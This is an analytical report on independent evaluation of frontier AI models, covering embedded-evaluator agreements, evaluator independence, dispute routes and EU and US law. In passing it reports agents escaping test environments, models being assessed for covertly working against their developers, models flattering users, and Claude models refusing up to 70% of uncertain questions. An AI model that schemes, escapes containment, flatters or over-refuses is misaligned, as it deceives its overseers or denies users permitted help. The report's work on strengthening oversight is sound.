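### Employee-level access and OpenAI's first assessors

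On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to embed independent evaluators with the access of an employee, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on what such arrangements should include. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), comes from a network of third-party evaluators and sets five conditions:

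1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, their evidence and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
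4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that will survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with relevant staff, except where this would expose sensitive data about customers or other third parties.

OpenAI signed its first agreements in November with four organisations, a choice that at least partly met the second condition. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal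 workings of models, will monitor and help debug training runs.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would let assessors use part of what its own researchers work with, such as monitoring systems, training data, source code and checkpoints.

Critics think this falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

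Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also reports a footnote in which OpenAI says its plan for METR is less extensive than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, who afterwards said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". A fired employee may well resent the company, but Korbak knows better than most critics what outside evaluators need.

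OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which don't include Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be meeting the Accord's terms while walking back Altman's stronger pledge.

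The lack of settled standards is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. OpenAI also had the forum's five conditions to work from for two months before it signed.

The limits on conversations are the hardest to defend. Apollo already can't publish what employees say without an attestation or independent evidence, so the list of approved staff adds little protection against publication. It may reduce the risk of a private leak, but it makes assessors less likely to hear about problems that nobody thought to write down. For example, METR learned about the flaws in one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 from a private reply.

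Access to Slack may matter less than the critics suggest for some of the questions in these assessments. Apollo is checking specific claims, such as whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and training records are probably better evidence for that than staff messages. Apollo will have results from reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning, and can query intermediate versions of the models.

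Apollo also has far more time than earlier visitors. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. The two researchers from METR and Redwood had three weeks for their pilot, while Apollo's six people have four months. If everyone works full time, Apollo's team will put in about 17 times as much work as went into the pilot.

But limiting an assessment to narrow claims lets the developer largely choose the questions, because it has to agree to them. None of the four assessments covers OpenAI's decisions about capability thresholds, so they would probably not lead to a dispute like the one over Anthropic's acceleration threshold.

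### Payment and the next invitation

Many evaluators are so small that they depend on the companies they assess. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare this dependence to that of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also warn about assessors who hold shares in AI companies or later take jobs there, and cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in favour of management.

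METR takes no payment from developers, and Apollo Research excludes staff who have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. Apollo's rule covers personal conflicts but not the income of Apollo itself, which also sells safety products.

Goodfire looks the least independent of OpenAI's four assessors, because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Its public reports may therefore include little about where Goodfire and OpenAI disagree. Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement seems a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, and its work may still make models safer.

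Anthropic made a very different first choice, the consulting firm Accenture. It announced the partnership on 18 September, the day the forum published its letter. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including direct conversations with staff. Each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least \$200 million a year, about 20 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

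Anthropic's promise on access is closer to the letter's fifth condition than OpenAI's agreements are. The first condition is more of a problem, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If it has significant other business with Anthropic, or hopes to win some, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience with business customers as an advantage. That experience should help Accenture test how companies use the models, but is less obviously useful for judging whether a model hides its intentions during training.

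Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture will work with other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but increase the worry about trade secrets.

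The forum had published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, and its letter cites the Frontier Risk Report as an early use of that standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. In his reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. It also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

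A better checklist could close these gaps. Bak-Coleman's other objection is harder to answer: an evaluator needs another invitation to test the next model, and may soften its criticism to get one. METR's refusal of payment doesn't remove this pressure, because it still needs access from the companies. A developer doesn't have to give a reason for ending its relationship with an evaluator, so outsiders would struggle to show that it was punishing the evaluator for its findings.

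The same imbalance affects the terms. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, and several of its leaders signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce agreed to work with only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. If Transluce had insisted on the letter's conditions, OpenAI could have gone ahead with the other three.

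This pressure would be lower if the developer guaranteed the evaluator access to its next few models, whatever the evaluator found in the first. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Apollo will need OpenAI's agreement to continue it.

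## How disputes are handled without a legal route

An evaluator that manages to publish an unwelcome finding still can't make the developer act on it. The best evidence on what developers do next is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

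Because not every finding calls for a response, the researchers kept only the 211 adverse findings that came from empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own public frameworks. They then looked at 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company.

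A mitigation counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. Private fixes and public fixes that didn't mention the evaluator were therefore excluded.

This limits what we can conclude from the 86%. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) had a response that met the definition. If developers publicly credit half of the fixes they make, they fixed about 28% of the problems. If they credit a quarter, they fixed about 56%. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of fixes they credit, but it may be low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, and a company that doesn't name its evaluators can't credit them with a fix.

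Still, developers have some reason to publicise their fixes, as OpenAI did after AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, so they are unlikely to have quietly fixed nearly all of the other 154 problems. The 14% could also make developers look better than they are, because a documented safeguard counts even if no outsider has checked that it works.

Governments rarely intervened. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

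### What each voluntary route can change

A developer and an evaluator who disagree have several options that don't involve a regulator or a court:

| Route | What it can change | Who decides | Is the decision public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual comments on a draft | Errors and confidential details in the report | The evaluator, unless its contract lets the developer approve the text | Rarely |
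| Published reply | How readers interpret the result | Each side, for its own text | Yes |
| Re-test | The score, or confidence in a fix | Before release, the developer, because it controls access | Only if someone publishes the result |
| Correction by the evaluator | The score and the ranking | The evaluator | Usually |
| Second evaluator | Confidence in the first result | Before release, the developer | Depends on the contract |
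| Developer's safety committee or board | Access, safeguards or release | The company's leaders or directors | Rarely |
| Employee's internal complaint | Whether senior people look at a decision again | The company's compliance staff, then its leaders | No |

Comments on a draft can correct a mistake before anyone relies on it. For example, Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing METR's draft review. The public rarely sees such exchanges.

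A developer's comments carry more weight when it must also approve the text. In October 2026 Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. Under Anthropic's terms, a new evaluator can't settle a dispute by publishing over the company's objection, even though an unproven relationship most needs protection during a dispute.

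Google DeepMind's outside testers may not have had their own report for the company to dispute. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a process in which the testers' analyses and raw data went to the company's experts, who rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports internally. An outside tester could therefore provide evidence of a serious problem without having any say in how the company rated it.

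A published reply doesn't change the score, but it gives readers the developer's reasons for disputing it. It can also change what the evaluator publishes later, as OpenAI's objection to the ARC-AGI-3 harness may have done.

An evaluator who wants to re-test a model before release depends on the developer for time and access. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a developer decides whether to release a model. Developers rarely commit to letting outsiders complete that cycle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy at the time 50% on replication, because the company promised to publish key evaluation materials but didn't require any third party to replicate the results.

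Evaluators can correct their own work without anyone's approval. In March 2026 METR fixed its time-horizon calculations, which lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%. A 20% cut turns a 15-hour horizon into a 12-hour one, which is small relative to the confidence intervals but affects every comparison with older models. In April ARC Prize revised the scores in its paper on ARC-AGI-3, and the best score went from 0.37% to 0.50%. Both scores were close to zero, so the revision barely changed the estimate of what models could do, but it moved the lead from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

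Self-correction works well for errors that the evaluator accepts. If a developer reports an error and the evaluator disagrees, the evaluator is judging a complaint against itself. A public record of complaints, with the old scores kept beside the new ones, would let readers see how it decided.

### Finding a second evaluator

A second evaluator can repeat the original test or try a different method. Repeating the test helps find scoring mistakes and unlucky runs, while a different method is more likely to reveal that the original setup was too weak. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recognises both uses, and also suggests using third parties for expertise that a developer lacks.

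There are few evaluators to choose from. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. That leaves about two outside evaluations per card, and the same organisations appear repeatedly across developers. Some of them receive money from the developers they help to evaluate.

Rival developers have the staff and computing power to do this work. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, after giving each other special access with relaxed filters. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, while Anthropic's Claude models often flattered users and refused up to 70% of questions they were unsure about.

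Rivals have a motive to exaggerate problems in each other's models, but because OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other, each had a chance to expose the other's exaggerations. The models were already on sale, so neither company risked delaying a release. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests. If a release had depended on the tests, a dispute like that could have delayed it.

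### Taking a dispute to the board or to compliance

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest written route for an outside evaluator to raise a dispute. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that Transluce can go to the committee directly if the other steps aren't enough.

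The route covers disagreements about access, redactions and other working conditions. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention disputes about whether a finding is correct, or any duty to publish the committee's decisions. However, the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, including anything about unreleased models that Transluce can't publish. The directors will therefore have the evidence to question management, though outsiders may never learn whether they do.

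OpenAI employees have a separate route under the company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). They can report a safety concern, such as a breach of the Preparedness Framework, to the compliance team, either anonymously or by name. The team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can close the matter on the basis of that check, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee.

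This review "is not considered a formal investigation", unlike the process for misconduct. Someone who reports misconduct can normally expect an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, and investigators gather documents and interview people. Intentionally breaching a safety policy counts as misconduct, but honestly misreading a threshold is a safety concern. An employee who thinks colleagues misjudged an evaluation in good faith therefore gets a review of how those colleagues made the decision, but no promise of a ruling on whether it was right.

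The employee is told when the review ends and may report to an outside authority at any time, without telling OpenAI first. That protection matters because an insider may be the only person who knows that an evaluator received incomplete data.

### Auditors, drug regulators and accident investigators

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. Three examples from these industries show how such procedures might work for disputes.

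Financial auditors have standard ways to disagree in public. If the accounts contain a material error that doesn't affect them as a whole, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the stated problem. If the error is pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. A company listed in the United States that changes auditors has to disclose recent disagreements with the previous auditor.

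An AI evaluator could borrow auditors' vocabulary. METR's time-horizon measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol would then have been something close to "no opinion". But auditors work from detailed accounting standards and records of past transactions. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for a credible harness, and a capability ceiling depends partly on attempts that nobody has made yet.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a drug company appeal a scientific decision to a more senior official. The company can't introduce new data in the appeal, and the agency aims to reply within 30 days. Keeping the evidence fixed is a good idea for AI too, because it separates disputes about what the results mean from requests for more tests.

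A drug company wants its FDA appeal decided quickly, because an unapproved drug normally stays off the market in the meantime. An AI developer has little reason to hurry, because it can usually release its model while the dispute continues. The FDA procedure also protects companies from a regulator's mistakes, but in AI it is usually the outside critic who has nowhere to appeal.

Accident investigation offers a better model for following up on findings. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an air crash, the airline and the manufacturer can supply expertise and propose findings, but they don't take part in the board's analysis. They can later ask the board to reconsider if they have new evidence or can show that it made an error. The board can't force anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but it publishes them, tracks the replies and rates each reply as acceptable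 or unacceptable.

A similar public register for AI would remove much of the uncertainty in the Belfer study, because it would show which findings a developer had not answered. The comparison works best for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which leave logs to examine, and less well before release, when the evaluator is arguing about harm that hasn't happened and the developer is waiting to launch.

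### A hypothetical dispute

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a task that represents a dangerous hacking skill. The model fails all 20 attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens each, and the developer places it below the threshold. An outside evaluator allows 50 million tokens per attempt and records 4 successes in 20. The figures are invented, except those from earlier evaluations.

The two results may not conflict. If the budget made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about one time in nine. But a single genuine success shows that the model can do the task, so both sides should start by reading the transcripts of the four successful runs. If the model cheated in all four, the evaluator withdraws the finding and the dispute is over.

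If at least one success is genuine, the two sides need a shared protocol before anyone runs more tests. They agree on the same checkpoint, harness and scoring rules, and on 60 attempts at each budget. They also agree that a success rate above 5% at the larger budget counts as having the skill. In 60 attempts:

- Seven or more successes count as above 5%, because a model with a true rate of 5% would do that well only about 3% of the time.
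- No successes count as below 5%, because a model with a true rate of 5% would fail every attempt slightly less than 5% of the time.
- One to six successes leave the question open.

The number of attempts affects how likely the test is to detect a capability. A model with a true success rate of 20% would get at least seven successes in 60 attempts about 97% of the time. With only 20 attempts, it would need at least four successes to provide comparable evidence, and it would get them only 59% of the time. The 5% line is also a choice, and for an attacker who can try fifty times, it would have to be much lower and the test much longer.

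In the joint re-run, staff from both sides watch the runs and score them separately before comparing scores. The model succeeds once in 60 attempts with a token budget of 10 million and 11 times in 60 with 50 million. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times, so the larger budget almost certainly helps. Under the agreed rule, the developer's conclusion about the model was wrong, although its original result was accurate for the setup it used.

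A re-run of 120 attempts would cost at most about \$1,200, based on AISI's average of around \$10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit. The time spent reading transcripts would probably cost more. The result would be narrow. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluations reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

### The referee and the release

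The developer might now argue that 50 million tokens is an unrealistic budget for an attacker. More runs can't settle that, so the two sides take it to a referee. They should have chosen the referee before the evaluation began, when neither knew whom the choice would favour. As in an FDA appeal, the referee looks only at the existing evidence. This dispute is fairly easy to resolve because, at \$10 per attempt and 11 successes in 60 attempts, an attacker would pay about \$55 per success.

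Choosing the referee is harder. Another nonprofit evaluator may need future access from the same developer, and a rival developer has a commercial interest in the outcome. A government body can handle classified information and doesn't need the developer's money, but it may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Each side could instead choose one member of a panel, and those two could choose a third. This would spread the risk, but the panel would take longer to assemble.

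The two sides also need a rule for handling the release during the dispute. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before the re-run, that the model has the skill. If it does, releasing it without extra safeguards would cause \$200 million of damage before the dispute ends. Delaying the release for two weeks would cost \$40 million. Releasing it with strict safeguards would cost \$5 million in lost business and prevent 90% of the damage.

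| Choice during the dispute | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release as planned | 0.5 × \$200 million = \$100 million |
| Hold for two weeks | \$40 million |
| Release with strict safeguards | \$5 million + 0.5 × 0.1 × \$200 million = \$15 million |

With these numbers, the developer should release the model with strict safeguards. If the safeguards prevented less than 65% of the damage, holding the release would be better. AISI quickly jailbroke GPT-5.5, so a developer shouldn't simply assume that its safeguards would prevent 90%.

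Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the weights. Releasing one by mistake therefore risks all the damage that follows, while holding the release still delays it by two weeks. Holding is the better rule unless the possible damage is small.

A developer that makes the release decision alone has a reason to release too early, because it would bear most of the losses from a delay, while other people would suffer most of the damage from an error. A delay can also hurt the public, for instance when defenders have to wait for a model that would find flaws in their software.

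An evaluator could also misuse the rule by raising weak objections to delay a launch. Requiring at least one success that both sides accept as genuine, or that the referee confirms, would prevent most of this. A deadline would also help, as long as neither side can gain by stalling. If the developer withholds the checkpoint or refuses to agree on a protocol, the strict safeguards should stay in place after the deadline. If the evaluator misses its dates without good reason, the safeguards should lapse.

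A two-week process would be long by current standards, since METR had only 10 business days for its whole evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Developers could avoid much of the delay by giving evaluators the near-final model earlier and agreeing on the protocol before the first run.

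## Review and appeal under the law

In the European Union, a developer can challenge an official finding about its model in court. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, test it and restrict its sale. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. The Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market.

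### Which models face the strictest rules

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

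The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission can change this figure, or add benchmarks, through secondary legislation. The consolidated text of July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, keeps the figure at $10^{25}$.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't treat "high-impact" as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. A model that is as good at hacking as last year's best may therefore no longer meet the definition, although its attacks are no less harmful. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to that of a model that meets the definition, for example because very many people use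 it.

A model can be among the most advanced overall and still fall short of every capability threshold in its developer's framework.

### An example: arguing that a model isn't advanced enough

Suppose a company plans a model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

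$$6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.44 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The company should make this estimate before the main training run. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. If it settles its plans on 1 March 2027, the notice is due by 15 March. In the notice, the company gives the compute to two significant figures, $1.4 \times 10^{25}$, and explains the estimate. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

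The company may contest the classification, but it has to send its arguments with the notice. The model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence consists of forecasts. Suppose the company predicts a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the best existing model scores 173. At the recent pace of about 14.5 points a year, its model would be about 19 months behind.

The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A small excess, such as 44%, helps the company a little.

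The Commission could reasonably ask what harness and budget the forecast assumes. It strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training techniques and expected use of tools, all of which affect the forecast. The company can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk, and the safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce that risk.

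If the Commission intends to reject the company's arguments, it sends the company a draft decision, and the company can see the file and reply. The Commission must give reasons in its final decision. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines sets a deadline for that decision, and the company's duties continue while it waits.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end on the day it informs the company, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially. Under the guidelines, a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, so additional training that raised the expected score from 150 to 165 would probably require a new notice. The Commission can also reverse its decision if the company's information was misleading, so a company that has told the Commission its model is 19 months behind will have to be careful not to contradict that when it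 advertises the launch.

If the Commission rejects the company's arguments, the company has two months under the EU's founding treaties to ask the General Court to annul the decision. The decision stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. EU judges check the facts, the reasoning and the procedure, but on complex technical questions they generally overrule the Commission only when it has made a manifest error. If the forecast and the company's doubts about it were both plausible, the company would probably lose. Even if it won, the court would annul the decision and leave the Commission to make a new one.

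Article 52 also allows reassessment, but only when the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers. A company whose arguments the Commission rejected at the notification stage can't request it.

Suppose instead that the Commission accepts the company's arguments in May 2027, then designates the model on 1 October because of its impact. The company can request reassessment on 1 April 2028 at the earliest. If the Commission keeps the designation on 1 June, the company can request again from 1 December. Each request must give new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess.

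An argument that the Commission misread the original benchmarks isn't new, so it belongs in court rather than in a request for reassessment. The deadline for going to court is in December 2027, and a company that waits for the first reassessment will miss it. Reassessment is better suited to a model that newer ones have since overtaken.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore also challenge the Commission's view of the burden of proof.

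### When the Commission tests a model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when a provider's information isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office first consults a board of representatives from the member states.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it. The experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms.

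The European Commission chooses who runs the evaluation, which is the biggest difference from voluntary arrangements between developers and evaluators. It can use its own staff or appoint outside experts. The details are in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists as in force since 10 August.

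The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and to everything the provider's own employees can use. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep unpublished test questions secret.

These powers cover access to the model more than interviews with the people who built it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate power to inspect premises and interview people, but that power applies to certain AI systems, such as products a company builds on its own model. An evaluator investigating how a model was trained might need both access to the model and interviews.

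The independence rules could exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research signed one with OpenAI in November, and METR works with several developers. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify them, and excluding all such evaluators would deprive the Commission of much of the available expertise. But if it appoints them, it relies on evaluators who may need the company they are testing to invite them back.

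A provider can object to an expert, giving reasons. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the legal criteria aren't met. This standard is hard to meet, but an easier one would let providers delay an evaluation by objecting to each expert in turn.

The rules are much less developed for cases where the provider disputes the result. They don't provide for a joint re-test or a technical referee, and they don't require the Commission to publish the evaluation. The provider's main chance to respond comes when the Commission proposes to act on the findings. The Commission then judges a dispute over a test it ordered itself, and a court can review its decision.

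### Measures, fines and the court

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request.

The two sides can also settle. If, during talks with the AI Office, a provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider might accept extra monitoring this way without conceding that its model has the disputed capability.

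Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation for products. Before the Commission takes a measure, it normally has to state its exact grounds and give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that took care but made an honest mistake about a model's capabilities shouldn't be fined.

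Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider also receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, as long as they don't share the contents with the provider.

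This would be the provider's best opportunity to challenge an evaluation, because its experts could look for broken tasks, cheating or scoring errors. But the right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation doesn't specify whether transcripts of the Commission's own test runs count as internal documents. If they do, and the preliminary findings don't mention them, the provider may have to dispute a score without seeing the runs that produced it.

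The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Judges therefore have more freedom to change a fine than to decide whether a company's model is among the most advanced.

A model normally stays on the market during this process. But in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making the model available, before it opens proceedings. It needs only an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

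### What an outside evaluator can do

These rights belong to the provider. An evaluator who believes a provider has understated its model's capabilities has no equivalent way to force a decision. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about those duties. If a complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, it must hear the company's views before closing them. The AI Office also runs an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors. An embedded evaluator might qualify, though using the channel doesn't guarantee a ruling on the evaluator's finding.

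Other evaluators can write to the AI Office or to members of the scientific panel and hope that someone takes up the matter.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

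Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). However, Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it. A voluntary code of practice goes further and asks signatories to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, so the Act's weaker wording matters more for companies that haven't.

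In the autumn the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

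Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the Commission might open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. No contested classification, compulsory evaluation or fine for a general-purpose model has become public, so nobody knows how the Commission or the courts would handle a dispute over a capability ceiling.

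The first court case may instead be about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

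That answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run and providers must assess risks throughout. The two positions are compatible if the early duties apply only to models that a company intends to sell. But then a company could keep its most capable model for internal research, as Anthropic has done with several models, and the Commission might have no power to test it unless something went wrong.

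The EU also hasn't settled how a provider and the evaluators it hires should resolve their disagreements. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November for a January 2027 workshop, the AI Office asks experts how to resolve disputes about the scope of an embedded evaluation and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require developers to use any.

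| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | The provider; the AI Office or its experts can also do so | The developer and any third parties it uses |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The developer |
| What must the developer hand over? | Information and, on request, access to the model | Public reports, plus risk summaries and incident reports to the state |
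| How can it contest a finding? | Written replies, then court | By defending itself if the attorney general sues |
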